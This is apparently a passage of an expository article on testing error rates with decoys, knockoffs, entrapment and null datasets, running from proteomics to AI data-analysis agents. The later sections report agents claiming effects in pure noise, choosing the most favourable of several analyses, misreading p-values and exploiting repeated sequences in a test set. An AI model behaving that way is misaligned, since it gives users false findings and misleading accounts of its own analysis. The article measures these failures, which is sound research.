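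One is also exactly the right amount to add. Rank all the wrong matches by score. If each is a target or a decoy with equal probability, the number of wrong targets above the first decoy is like the number of heads before the first tail, which averages just under one. The same holds for each later gap between decoys. A threshold that lets in *D* decoys spans *D* + 1 gaps, so if *V* is the number of wrong targets it lets in, the average of *V*/(*D* + 1) is at most one. The share of reported targets that are wrong is

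*V*/*T* = *V*/(*D* + 1) × (*D* + 1)/*T*.

The first factor averages at most one, and the researcher has kept the second below the chosen level, so the expected share of wrong targets is also below that level.

The proof also requires the coin tosses to be independent. One peptide often produces many spectra, and if the program misidentifies one of them, it will probably misidentify the others in the same way. These spectra do not count as separate tosses, for the same reason that ten variants of one template do not count as ten null inputs. The guarantee of He and colleagues therefore covers lists of peptides, each counted once with its best score, but not lists of spectra.

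### Why the base rate drops out

Decoy competition needs no separate estimate of the base rate. Only spectra without a correct match produce many decoy hits, so the decoy count rises and falls with the number of such spectra.

Suppose an experiment yields 10,000 spectra, and the program correctly identifies 6,000 of them with scores above the threshold. For each of the other 4,000, the best target and the best decoy each have an independent 5% chance of clearing the threshold. At least one clears it for 390 spectra (9.75%), and the higher-scoring one is a target half the time, so the program accepts 195 wrong targets and 195 decoys. Dividing the 195 decoys by the 6,195 accepted targets gives an estimate of 3.1%, which matches the true share of accepted targets that are wrong. In a poorer sample with only 1,000 identifiable spectra, the program would accept about 439 wrong targets and 439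 decoys at the same threshold, and the estimate would rise to 31% without anyone entering a base rate.

Some laboratories search targets and decoys separately, so that every spectrum gets a best target and a best decoy. In the first sample, 500 of the 10,000 decoy matches would clear the threshold, a null report rate of 5%. Dividing 500 by the 6,200 accepted targets gives 8%, well above the true 3.2%, because the 500 include decoy matches for spectra that the program identified correctly, which make up 6,000 of the 10,000. To correct the 8%, the researcher has to multiply it by the share of target matches that are wrong, here 40%, and estimating that share brings back the base-rate problem.

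Competition works only if the system chooses between a real candidate and a matched fake. If the system judges inputs one at a time, the tester has only the null report rate.

### Wrong matches on purpose

Researchers can check the equal-chance assumption by searching real spectra with the correct answers excluded. A 2017 paper on MSFragger, a search program, did this with peptides that carried a chemical modification such as oxidation, which adds about 16 units of mass. The first search allowed for modifications and identified these peptides. The second search, of the same spectra, did not allow for them, so every match should have been wrong and about half should have been decoys. The paper reported six targets for every decoy with one of the two modifications tested and nine with the other. At six to one, a claimed false discovery rate of 1% would really be about 6%.

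Freestone, Noble and Keich (2024), in *Re-investigating the correctness of decoy-based false discovery rate control in proteomics*, repeated the test and found far less bias, with targets making up 55.5% of the matches for the first modification and 53.2% for the second. Some spectra contain fragments of two peptides, so a match assumed to be wrong can be correct, which contaminates the null. Removing such spectra lowered the figures to 54.3% and 52.3%. At 54.3%, there are about 1.2 wrong targets per decoy, so a claimed false discovery rate of 1% is really about 1.2%. Freestone and colleagues did not consider this enough to show that the decoy method fails. They suggested several reasons why the 2017 analysis found more bias, including its use of PeptideProphet, a program that rescores matches with a trained model.

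### Knockoff variables

Emery, Hasam and colleagues (2019) note that the same competition became popular outside chemistry after Barber and Candès (2014) gave it a general theory in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*. Barber and Candès want to find which of many variables affect an outcome, for example which mutations make HIV resistant to a drug. They assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of the variables plus Gaussian noise, so a discovery is false if the variable's true weight is zero.

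Correlation makes this hard. If a harmless mutation often occurs alongside one that causes resistance, it will be correlated with resistance as well. A fake variable therefore has to be as exposed to such borrowed correlation as the real one it competes with. For each variable *X*ⱼ, Barber and Candès construct a *knockoff* that meets these conditions:

- The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the original variables do.
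- The knockoff of *X*ⱼ has the same correlation with every other original variable as *X*ⱼ itself has.
- The knockoff of *X*ⱼ resembles *X*ⱼ as little as the other conditions allow, because a near-copy would make real effects hard to detect.

The analyst builds the knockoffs without looking at the outcome. Together, these conditions produce a form of exchangeability called the *swap condition*. Swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs leaves the table of correlations among all the variables unchanged. If the swapped variables have no effect on the outcome, the distribution of their correlations with the outcome also stays the same.

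The analyst then fits one model to the originals and knockoffs together. Barber and Candès use the lasso, a regression with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. As the penalty falls, variables enter the model one by one, usually the strongest first. Each pair gets a score *W*ⱼ whose size is the penalty at which the first of the two entered. The score is positive if the original entered first and negative if the knockoff did. For a variable with no effect, the sign is a fair coin toss. To hold the false discovery rate to *q*, the analyst finds the smallest threshold *t* for which

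(1 + number of scores at or below −*t*) / (number of scores at or above *t*) ≤ *q*,

and selects the variables with scores of at least *t*. This is (*D* + 1)/*T* again, with knockoff wins as the decoys.

Barber and Candès proved that the false discovery rate is then at most *q*, regardless of the correlations between variables, the effect sizes or how many variables matter. The basic construction needs at least twice as many observations as variables, but an extension needs only more observations than variables. Without the 1 added to the knockoff count, the procedure controls only a slightly modified rate, which can differ noticeably from the false discovery rate when few variables are selected.

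A simulation in the same paper compares knockoffs with a simpler null, fake variables made by randomly reordering the rows of the data. These fakes keep their correlations with one another. The simulation has 300 observations of 100 variables, with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, and 30 of the variables affect the outcome. With a target false discovery rate of 20%, knockoffs gave a rate of 12.29% over 1,000 trials, and the reordered variables gave 45.61%. Reordering destroys the correlation between the fakes and the 30 variables that matter. The 70 useless originals still have that correlation, so they enter the model well before the fakes, which are under-matched nulls.

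*Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced *Model-X* knockoffs, which drop the assumption of a weighted sum. The outcome may depend on the variables in any way, and a variable counts as null if it adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. In return, the analyst has to know the joint distribution of the variables, and swapping a variable with its knockoff must leave the whole joint distribution of variables and knockoffs unchanged, not only the correlations. *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (2018) shows that this requirement can be loosened slightly in medical studies where the proportion of patients with a disease is far higher than in the population. Knockoffs modelled on the healthy participants alone are still valid in these studies, because they only need to reflect how each null variable depends on the others, which is the same in both groups.

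In practice, analysts usually have to estimate the distribution. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) points out that the signs of null variables are then no longer exactly fair coin tosses, so the knockoffs are only approximate negative controls. This weakens the guarantee. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Transformational Sparsity* (2021) describes a later result that gives approximate control depending on the distance from exchangeability. The distance is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

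In the simulations in *Panning for Gold*, fitting the covariance too closely to a limited sample made the procedure too conservative. When the estimated covariances were off by nearly 50%, the results were almost the same as with the true ones. At nearly 100% off, the procedure found slightly fewer real effects, and with still worse estimates it found almost nothing, true or false. But the reordered variables show that a different mismatch can raise the false discovery rate to more than twice its intended level.

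### Scoring models that learn to recognise decoys

Traditional scores measure how well the predicted and observed fragments match, regardless of whether the peptide is a target or a decoy. Many laboratories now add a program such as Percolator, which rescores the matches with a model trained to separate targets from decoys. This identifies more peptides, but the model may also learn features that distinguish decoys from incorrect targets. If it lowers the scores of decoys because of those features, incorrect targets stay above the threshold while fewer decoys remain there to estimate their number.

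Danilova, Voronkova and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in False Discovery Rate Estimation in Mass-Spectrometry-Based Peptide Identification*, traced one such leak to a single feature used by Percolator, the number of missed cuts in a peptide. Trypsin, the enzyme that usually cuts the proteins, cuts after the amino acids K and R unless P comes next, so it leaves the peptide FLAYRPK whole. Reversing the letters between the two ends gives the decoy FPRYALK, which has a missed cut because Y now follows R. In a yeast dataset restricted to fully cut peptides, no target had a missed cut, but 5,226 of the 69,705 matches were to decoys that did. Percolator gave those decoys lower scores, which distorted the estimated false discovery rate by 6–8%.

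A flexible model can distinguish targets from decoys without such an obvious clue. Danilova and colleagues trained a neural network to tell the predicted spectra of real yeast peptides from those of reversed ones. It reached an AUC of 0.902, meaning that a randomly chosen target scored higher than a randomly chosen decoy about 90% of the time, where chance would be 50%. As a null control, they split the real peptides at random into two groups and trained the network to separate them. The AUC fell to 0.543, so memorisation explains little of the original result. They suspect that reversal changes which amino acids tend to occur near the ends of a peptide.

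They also trained a set of weights to make a standard matching score high for targets and low for decoys. With the weighted score, they could accept targets for all 69,705 spectra at an estimated false discovery rate of about 7%. Danilova and colleagues say the matches may all be garbage.

More realistic decoys can inflate the estimated false discovery rate. Some reversed peptides have exactly the same predicted spectrum as the original. When the original is in the sample, its decoy also scores highly because it matches a real signal, much as a contaminated null does, and the estimate comes out too high if targets and decoys are searched separately. In data from a malaria parasite, 221 of 2,639 identified spectra had a peptide and its own reversed decoy as their two best matches. A more elaborate random model of protein sequences would produce decoys that are harder for a network to recognise,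 but more of them would be too similar to real peptides.

### Entrapment

A program's decoy count will not show whether the program has learned to recognise decoys. An *entrapment* experiment adds a second set of false sequences, often taken from an organism that is absent from the sample, such as the plant *Arabidopsis* when the sample is human cells, or made by shuffling the real sequences again. The program treats these sequences as ordinary targets and makes decoys for them too. Only the tester knows that every entrapment hit is false.

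Freestone and colleagues used this method to test Percolator and PeptideProphet on a mixture of 18 known proteins. The measured false discovery rates were mostly above the claimed ones. At a claimed 1%, PeptideProphet's highest measured rate was 2.72%, or 9.95% with the default filter of the software that runs it. They also found a flaw in Percolator's design. It trains on two thirds of the spectra and scores the remaining third, but spectra of the same peptide can fall on both sides of the split, so Percolator can end up scoring peptides it was trained on. When they analysed the experiment's nine runs separately, which reduces such repeats, most of Percolator's excess disappeared, but PeptideProphet's increased. *How to Train a Postprocessor for Tandem Mass Spectrometry Proteomics Database Search* (Freestone, Käll and colleagues, 2025) introduced a corrected version of Percolator.

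Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, show that dividing entrapment hits by all reported hits, the simplest calculation, gives only a lower bound on the share of false discoveries, because it ignores wrong matches to the original targets. If the entrapment and original sets are the same size and wrong matches fall on them equally, doubling the lower bound gives an upper bound. With 60 entrapment hits among 10,000 reported hits, the share lies between 0.6% and 1.2%, which is consistent with a claimed rate of 1% but does not confirm it. Wen and colleagues also derived a tighter upper bound by pairing each real peptide with a shuffled copy and checking which of the two scored higher. They reviewed 17 published entrapment analyses and found that only three had used a method that could support the claim that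 the software controlled its error rate.

They then tested the software itself. In older experiments, the instrument selects peptides to fragment one by one. Four programs for such data gave results close to their claimed rates on a human cell line. Newer *data-independent* experiments fragment everything within a range of masses at once, so each spectrum mixes fragments of many peptides. Wen and colleagues ran DIA-NN and Spectronaut on ten data-independent datasets and EncyclopeDIA on four. The table gives some of the lower and upper bounds, in percent, for a claimed rate of 1%. For DIA-NN and Spectronaut, the peptide columns count each charge state of a peptide separately.

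| Sample | Spectronaut, peptides | Spectronaut, proteins | EncyclopeDIA, peptides | EncyclopeDIA, proteins | DIA-NN, peptides | DIA-NN, proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 0.8–1.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 0.4–0.8 | 4.3–5.2 | 0.6–1.0 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Mouse | 0.7–1.4 | 1.3–1.9 | not tested | not tested | 0.7–1.3 | 0.8–1.1 |
| Human (Lumos instrument) | 0.7–1.3 | 2.0–3.0 | 0.7–1.2 | 6.7–9.1 | 0.9–1.7 | 2.1–2.6 |
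| Single cell | 3.8–7.6 | 3.0–5.6 | not tested | not tested | 2.3–4.7 | 2.0–3.5 |

For proteins, the lower bound was above 1% in 21 of the 24 combinations of program and dataset. The evidence for peptides is much weaker. Of the 24 results, 20 were inconclusive, two supported the claimed rate, and two were clear failures, both on the single-cell data. On those data, DIA-NN reported up to 48% more peptides than it would have at a threshold where the entrapment estimate was 1%.

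Learned scorers may explain part of this. In *Disc-Hub*, Yu, Wu and Song (2025) compared four kinds of classifier on data-independent experiments, using *Arabidopsis* sequences as entrapment. A neural network trained and tested on the same peptides, as in DIA-NN, exceeded its claimed false discovery rate on blood plasma, where there are few peptides to find. When each model scored only peptides left out of its training, the measured rate stayed below the claimed one for every classifier and dataset. But Yu and colleagues used the lower-bound calculation, so the true rates could still have been higher than claimed.

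Wen and colleagues used shuffled sequences for their main results. Madej and Lam object that testing shuffled decoys with more shuffled sequences is circular, since both may differ from real proteins in the same way. Wen and colleagues grant that the argument has some merit, but reply that a lower bound assumes only that the sample does not contain the entrapment sequences. The failures in the table therefore stand, and the objection applies more to the two favourable results. Foreign sequences have problems too, because the tester has to decide how distantly related the organism should be, and traces of it may have contaminated the sample.

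Developers of two of the programs have raised doubts about entrapment without mentioning this study. *Systematic Assessment of Entrapment Approaches in DIA Proteomics FDR Validation*, a poster abstract from Biognosys, the company behind Spectronaut, warns that a badly designed set of entrapment sequences can make software look better or worse than it is. Vadim Demichev (2025), who wrote DIA-NN, warned in a social media post that pre-trained models can "covertly" inflate the false discovery rate in a way that entrapment will not show.

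One proposed remedy is pre-training. Burq, Stepec and colleagues trained a large model without decoys, so that it could not learn to separate them from targets. But a model trained on many human samples might learn which human peptides laboratories usually find, and favour them whether or not they are present. Wrong matches would then fall on human peptides more often than on decoys or entrapment sequences, so counting decoy or entrapment hits would underestimate the number of wrong matches. A test in which no correct match is possible might still reveal this preference. Danilova and colleagues ran such a test on DRIP, a scorer trained on correct matches, by adding 19 units to the recorded mass of 3,368 spectra and searching them against yeast proteins. Every match was wrong, but DRIP scored targets above decoys with an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.51 for an untrained score.

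## Data-analysis agents given datasets with no effect

A data-analysis agent is a language model that writes and runs code to answer a user's question about a dataset. It picks the variables, fits the models and writes up a conclusion. It judges one dataset at a time, without a competing decoy, so a tester can measure only its null report rate.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behavioural measures, all random noise, and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether the data held any interesting patterns. The agent reported that better-educated people had fewer monthly leisure activities (*p* = 0.019). When Kucharski remarked that the agent had compared a lot of things, it corrected for about 25 tests and withdrew the finding. In a new session on the same data, the agent reported that women had twice as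 many leisure activities as men (*p* = 0.0001). That difference would remain significant after the same correction, yet the agent had not reported it when searching the data in the first session.

To estimate how often an agent reports an effect that isn't there, a tester needs many datasets with no effect, not just one. The tester can make these by scrambling the whole table, removing only the effect in question, or keeping the data and replacing the labels that mark who received the treatment. Each method leaves different structure in the data and so catches different mistakes.

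### Shuffling every column

Shuffling each column of a table separately keeps the column's values but breaks every link between columns. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) used this method to test POPPER, a system in which one agent proposes experiments that could refute a hypothesis and another runs them on existing data. POPPER turns each experiment's *p*-value into a score, *κp*^(*κ*−1), where *κ* is a constant between 0 and 1. It multiplies the scores and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10. If there is no effect, a valid *p*-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each score averages 1, and so does the running product. The chance that the product ever reaches 10 is then at most 10%.

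On three sets of shuffled data, POPPER accepted false hypotheses 8–10% of the time. When the researchers combined the *p*-values with Fisher's method, which assumes independence, the rate was 17–31%. POPPER's guarantee on this error rate also fails if the agent computes its *p*-values badly. The rate on one of the sets rose from 8% to 78% when Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

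*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane et al., 2026) used the shuffle to test GPT-5.2-Codex, a general-purpose coding agent from OpenAI, on 11 datasets from BLADE. This benchmark pairs data from published research with yes-or-no questions, which the agent answered with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each dataset 100 times unshuffled and 100 times shuffled. Each run also included one of five changes that should not affect the answer, such as extra irrelevant columns, anonymous column names, or an opening sentence that predicted a yes or a no.

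They then applied two checks. The *Yes check* asks whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. It resamples the 100 scores 10,000 times and requires the resampled average to fall at or below 50 in fewer than 5% of cases. The *Overlap check* compares the distribution of scores on real data, *f*_real, with the distribution on shuffled data, *f*_null:

overlap = ∫ min(*f*_real(*x*), *f*_null(*x*)) d*x*, for *x* from 0 to 100.

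The overlap is 0 if the two distributions have no scores in common and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passes if its overlap is below 0.2. If real and shuffled data are equally likely, half the overlap is the lowest possible error rate when guessing from a single score which kind of data produced it.

| Dataset | Question | Mean score, shuffled | Mean score, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
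| teachingratings | Do better-looking instructors get better ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| amtl | Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| soccer | Do darker-skinned players get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| panda_nuts | Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| mortgage | Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
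| caschools | Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| crofoot | Do group size and location affect who wins contests between capuchin monkeys? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| hurricane | Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| reading | Does a simpler page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
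| affairs | Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| boxes | Does children's tendency to copy the majority vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

The agent usually answered no on shuffled data, where its average score was well below 50 for every dataset. But for each of the 11 questions, including the six that failed a check, at least one run on the real data gave a yes, so a user who ran the agent only once could have gotten a yes to any of them.

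On caschools, most of the overlap between the scores on real and shuffled data probably comes from real-data runs that gave a low score. The scores on shuffled data had a mean of 17.3 and a standard deviation of 11.1, so a score of 50 is about three standard deviations above that mean. The scores on real data varied much more, with a standard deviation of 19.9. If this reading is right, a yes on caschools is still fair evidence of a pattern, and the agent's main fault is that it often misses the pattern. Rewolinski and colleagues instead take the result as a warning that the agent's yes may not be grounded in the data. The overlap coefficient can't distinguish missed patterns from false reports, but the null report rate, which is the share of shuffled runs that score above 50, would measure the false reports separately.

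Borderline datasets also need many runs. Rewolinski and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 100 runs and checked how often these gave the same classification. For eight of the 11 datasets, agreement passed 95% within five to ten runs. For caschools it stayed below half until about 50 runs, and mortgage did not settle until about 100. Very small samples can mislead because if the first two or three scores all happen to be above 50, every resampled average is too, and the Yes check returns a *p*-value of about 0.0001.

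As a positive control, the researchers planted a signal of known strength. They fitted a linear regression to each dataset, kept its predictions *Ŷ*, and added random noise with variance

Var(*Ŷ*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*,

where *v* is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain. At *v* = 1%, the noise has 99 times the variance of the signal, and at 10% it has nine times. With no signal, all 11 datasets failed both checks. Scores generally rose and overlap fell as the signal grew. The exceptions were affairs and reading, whose questions ask about a particular direction. The planted signal ran the other way, so the agent was right to answer no more firmly.

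### Why noise sometimes gets a yes

Rewolinski and colleagues read the agent's explanations and traced most of the yes answers on shuffled data to two mistakes. One was misreading statistical significance. In a shuffled version of the affairs dataset, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. The agent's two tests gave *p*-values of 0.78 and 0.87, neither close to significant, but it scored the claim at 80. Misread *p*-values were also the most common failure in POPPER, where they accounted for 35.9% of the errors.

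The other mistake was to run several analyses and rely on the most favourable. In a shuffled version of panda_nuts, the agent fitted three models. One of them linked sex to nut-cracking at *p* = 0.012, but age and help were not significant, and a simpler regression found nothing. The agent called this a weak yes and scored it at 60. This error is easy to make because the question asks about three factors, any of which could look significant by chance even in a single model.

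The agent's assessments of its own analyses were little help in spotting such cases. A second copy of the agent read each finished analysis and estimated how many of 100 slightly different analyses would give a higher score. The rank correlation between these estimates and the other runs' actual results was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70 regardless of the analysis.

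### What the shuffle removes besides the effect

A shuffle also breaks the correlations among the covariates, the other variables in the table, and many false findings depend on those correlations. For example, schools with smaller classes may also be in richer districts, so an agent that doesn't adjust for income could attribute its effect on test scores to class size. After a shuffle, class size, income and test scores are all unrelated, and the same analysis finds nothing. The shuffled table is therefore an under-matched null for errors of this kind, like the reordered variables in Barber and Candès's simulation. Shuffling can also produce impossible data. In a table with several rows per animal, a chimpanzee's sex could change from one row to the next, and an agent that noticed might answer no for that reason alone.

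The test with no planted signal partly addresses this. It replaced the outcome with random numbers but left the covariates correlated, and the agent still did not lean towards yes on any dataset. But a random outcome is also unrelated to income, so this test can't reveal a failure to adjust for income. Rewolinski and colleagues list nulls with realistic covariate structure as a next step for research.

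*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes a medical dataset in which the exposure causes no harm. An analysis that adjusts for differences between patients before exposure correctly finds none, but one that adjusts for the medication and care they received afterwards can find harm that isn't there. Four agents ran 600 analyses in total on versions of the data. Three of them reported harm more often when the exposure was alcohol than when it was a vaccine, by 24, 44 and 56 percentage points, although the exposure was harmless in every version. Shuffling the table would have hidden this bias, because the choice of adjustment would then have made no difference.

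Rewolinski and colleagues also tried a null that contains a small effect. A school deciding whether to hire teachers needs to know that smaller classes help enough to justify the cost, so they rebuilt the null runs from data in which the predictors explained 1% of the variance. Two of the five datasets that had passed both checks, soccer and mortgage, no longer passed, because the agent's average answer to the weak signal was yes. That answer is statistically correct. With a single predictor and about 800 rows, a standard test detects a relationship of that size four times in five. The agent failed because this null requires a minimum effect size, while the original questions ask only whether a relationship exists. A tester who uses this null should state the minimum in the question.

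### Simulated returns and the cost of a stricter rule

Simulation can keep the structure that a shuffle destroys, because the tester writes the equations. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. The agents had to decide whether they could forecast later returns better than the historical average does. The return *r* and the true predictor *x* follow

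*r*ₜ₊₁ = *μ* + *βx*ₜ + *ε*ₜ₊₁ and *x*ₜ₊₁ = *φx*ₜ + *u*ₜ₊₁.

Setting *β* to zero removes the effect, but the predictors still drift slowly, and in some samples the shocks *ε* and *u* are correlated. This combination is known to make useless predictors look useful in a finite sample.

In 110 samples with no effect, Claude Opus 5.5 claimed it could beat the average in 34%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44% and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in 35%. A conventional regression test, corrected for the number of predictors, gave a false positive in 8%. Nobody had told the agents how much evidence to require, so these rates partly reflect how lenient each agent was. To separate leniency from skill, Liu loosened the regression test until it produced as many false positives as each agent. None of the three commercial agents then detected real predictors clearly more often than the test, and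 Qwen3-32B detected far fewer.

Liu next added a sentence telling the agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, allowing for everything they had tried. The table shows how this affected false positives and the detection of a real predictor that explained 1% of the variance in returns.

| Agent | False positives, no rule | False positives, 5% rule | Detection, no rule | Detection, 5% rule |
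|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

If 10% of real datasets contained such a predictor, about 80% of Opus's positive reports would be false without the rule and a little over a third with it. Sol had no false positives in 110 samples, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7%. At that rate, and with a detection rate of only 6%, almost 80% of Sol's few positive reports could still be false.

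The wording of the task also affected the agents. In a separate set of samples, some with a real predictor and some without, Opus claimed success in 32% when the task included a warning that forecasting was very unlikely to work, 61% when it included a statement that earlier research had found a real signal, and 46% when it included neither. Sol and Terra shifted even more. But in Rewolinski and colleagues' study, leading statements and the other changes together explained less than 6% of the variance in scores on any dataset. They instructed the agent to base its answer on statistical significance, which may have made it less suggestible.

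Those separate samples also included contaminated nulls. Liu had built them by resampling a limited pool of values derived from real returns, so some sequences appeared more than once. A few agents submitted models that matched repeated sequences and forecast the value that had followed before. This made the returns in those samples predictable in a way Liu had not intended, so Liu took the main error rates from samples with freshly generated shocks.

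### Removing only the treatment effect

A simulated randomised experiment lets the tester remove the effect and keep nearly everything else in a real dataset. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses real histories and outcomes from public databases, such as product sales on Amazon and the finishing positions of Formula 1 drivers. It assigns each product or driver to treatment or control by a simulated coin toss and gives the treatment no effect. The covariates keep their correlations with one another and with the outcome. Exchangeability holds exactly because the outcomes would have been the same under any assignment.

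Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments. The prompt stated that a product team believed the treatment worked and wanted to know whether the effect was significant at 5%. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed a set of features to adjust for, such as a customer's recent orders. Features that predict the outcome reduce noise in the comparison between treatment and control. A separate program computed the estimate and the *p*-value, so a model could produce a false positive only through its choice of analysis, not by misreading its statistics.

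When the models saw the result of every analysis on the complete data and chose which one to report, 9.6–12.5% of their reports were false positives, depending on the model. When the data instead arrived in ten batches and each model had to choose its analysis of a batch before seeing that batch's outcomes, the false-positive rate was 5.4–7.9%.

The second arrangement works because of how the program scores each unit. Suppose that a unit's outcome is *y*, and that the model's features lead to predictions *m*₁ for treatment and *m*₀ for control. If the coin toss puts the unit in treatment, its score is

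*m*₁ − *m*₀ + 2(*y* − *m*₁),

and if it goes into control, its score is

*m*₁ − *m*₀ − 2(*y* − *m*₀).

The average of the two is *m*₁ − *m*₀ + (*y* − *m*₁) − (*y* − *m*₀), which is zero. The predictions cancel however bad they are, as long as they do not depend on the coin flip. Selecting a model's features based on the results breaks that condition.

He and colleagues checked that the order of events was responsible. They ran all the analyses that the models had proposed under the batch rule, this time on the complete data, and reported the most significant result. The false positive rate went back up to 8.8–12.1%.

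Ten independent analyses at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. When the models searched the complete data, the pooled rate was only 11.1%, because all ten analyses used the same outcomes and the same coin tosses and usually gave similar answers. That rate corresponds to an effective number of about two independent analyses, which Kamitani and Shirakawa include in their formula for false positives. A tester could not have calculated the effective number from the number of rounds, and would have had to run the whole search on null data to find it.

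With the batch rule, the pooled rate was still above 5%, at 6.8% (95% interval 5.9–7.8%). The rate for the models' first analyses, which they proposed before seeing any results, was 7.5%. The interval treats all 2,640 experiments as independent. If the models analysed the same sets of coin tosses, as the compared methods did in the paper's main experiments, the interval is too narrow and the excess over 5% could be due to chance.

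Fixing an analysis in advance usually requires setting some data aside. Liu tried a fixed test on months withheld from the agents, which kept false positives to 5% or less but detected only 25–28% of the real predictors. In He and colleagues' experiments with a real effect, setting aside three of the ten batches for the search made the confidence intervals wider than using no adjustment. The batch rule avoids setting data aside by using each batch first for the estimate and then to guide the next analysis. With one set of features at a time, it made the intervals about 13% narrower than with no adjustment.

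Randomisation also limits what this null can test. Treated and untreated units differ only by chance, so an agent that ignores confounding will do no worse than one that handles it well. The null isolates the false positives that come from searching, and there is evidence that agents search in ordinary research too. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents repeatedly re-analysed an existing study, and their *p*-values bunched just below 0.05, mostly because they had searched over specifications, including different measures of employment. Two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. A reviewer who sees only one sound analysis cannot tell that an agent chose it for its *p*-value.

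### Days on which nobody intervened

A tester can also use real data in which the effect never existed. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, imagined a researcher who wants to show that a diet programme works. Participants record what they eat on the day before the programme and the day after, and a language model judges which day had fewer calories. As null inputs, Thomas and colleagues used pairs of consecutive days from MyFitnessPal, a food-diary app, with no programme in between. The diaries are not scrambled, so they keep the usual quirks of how people eat and record their meals.

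Thomas and colleagues used the calorie counts in the data to check for contamination. The second day had fewer calories in 50% of all 9,161 pairs and in 49 of the 100 pairs they used. They then tried 11 combinations of prompt wording and settings on 20 models and counted a false effect whenever a model picked the second day at least 53% of the time. This happened in 44 combinations of model and settings. In 32 of these (73%), the same settings did not produce the effect on the next model released. They therefore propose registering prompts and settings in advance and running the final analysis on a model that does not exist yet.

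The 53% threshold is too low to support much of this. A model choosing at random in each of the 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time, and would miss it on the next attempt 69% of the time. False effects appeared and recurred no more often than that in the study. They appeared in 44 (24%) of the 184 combinations that gave usable answers, and 73% of them failed to recur. Many may have been luck rather than successful manipulation. Thomas and colleagues note that significance at the 5% level requires 59%. Only two combinations reached that level, whereas random choice would have produced about eight.

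Their second null gives clearer evidence that settings matter. They asked the models whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before language models were in wide public use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it saw them one at a time, but 11–13 when it saw them in batches of ten. A tester who measures the null report rate one review at a time therefore learns little about a study that uses batches.

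### Placebo labels that keep the effect

Researchers sometimes cannot remove the effect from real-world data because the effect itself is in dispute. A common control keeps the outcomes and replaces the treatment labels with meaningless ones. If the result stays the same, the original finding looks spurious, but this inference can be wrong.

In 2025, Kusumegi and five colleagues reported in *Science* that researchers post more papers after they start using language models. They ran a detector on the abstracts of preprints and dated each author's adoption to the first month with a flagged abstract. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this dating rule creates an apparent rise even if the flags are random. Suppose that an author posts *μ* papers a month on average, with the monthly number following a Poisson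 distribution, and that each paper has a chance *p* of a flag. The month before the first flag contains, by definition, no flagged papers, so its average is only *μ*(1 − *p*). After the first flag, that restriction disappears and the average returns to *μ*. On the logarithmic scale that both teams use, output appears to rise by

log(*μ*) − log(*μ*(1 − *p*)) = −log(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 20% the result is 0.22, which looks like a 25% rise even though the author's behaviour has not changed. In simulations with no effect, the rise was significant at the 5% level 99.8% of the time.

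Renault and colleagues then tried placebo labels on the real papers. Their replication of the original analysis gave a rise of 0.36. Flagging abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find" gave 0.37 on average, and random flags gave 0.30. Applying the same detector to papers from before ChatGPT gave 0.11.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the dating rule causes a bias but deny that the placebos prove the rise is spurious. They object mainly that the placebo labels are not independent of real adoption. If an author goes from one paper a month to three after adopting a language model, random flags on 10% of papers raise the chance of a flag in any month from 10% to 27%, so the first random flag tends to come after the real adoption. The placebo then picks up part of the real effect, which makes it a contaminated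 null in the terms used here. In their data, real adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the placebo-treated authors as they would be if the labels were unrelated to adoption, even among authors with similar earlier output. The coin tosses in He and colleagues' experiments did not depend on anyone's output, so they could not have this problem.

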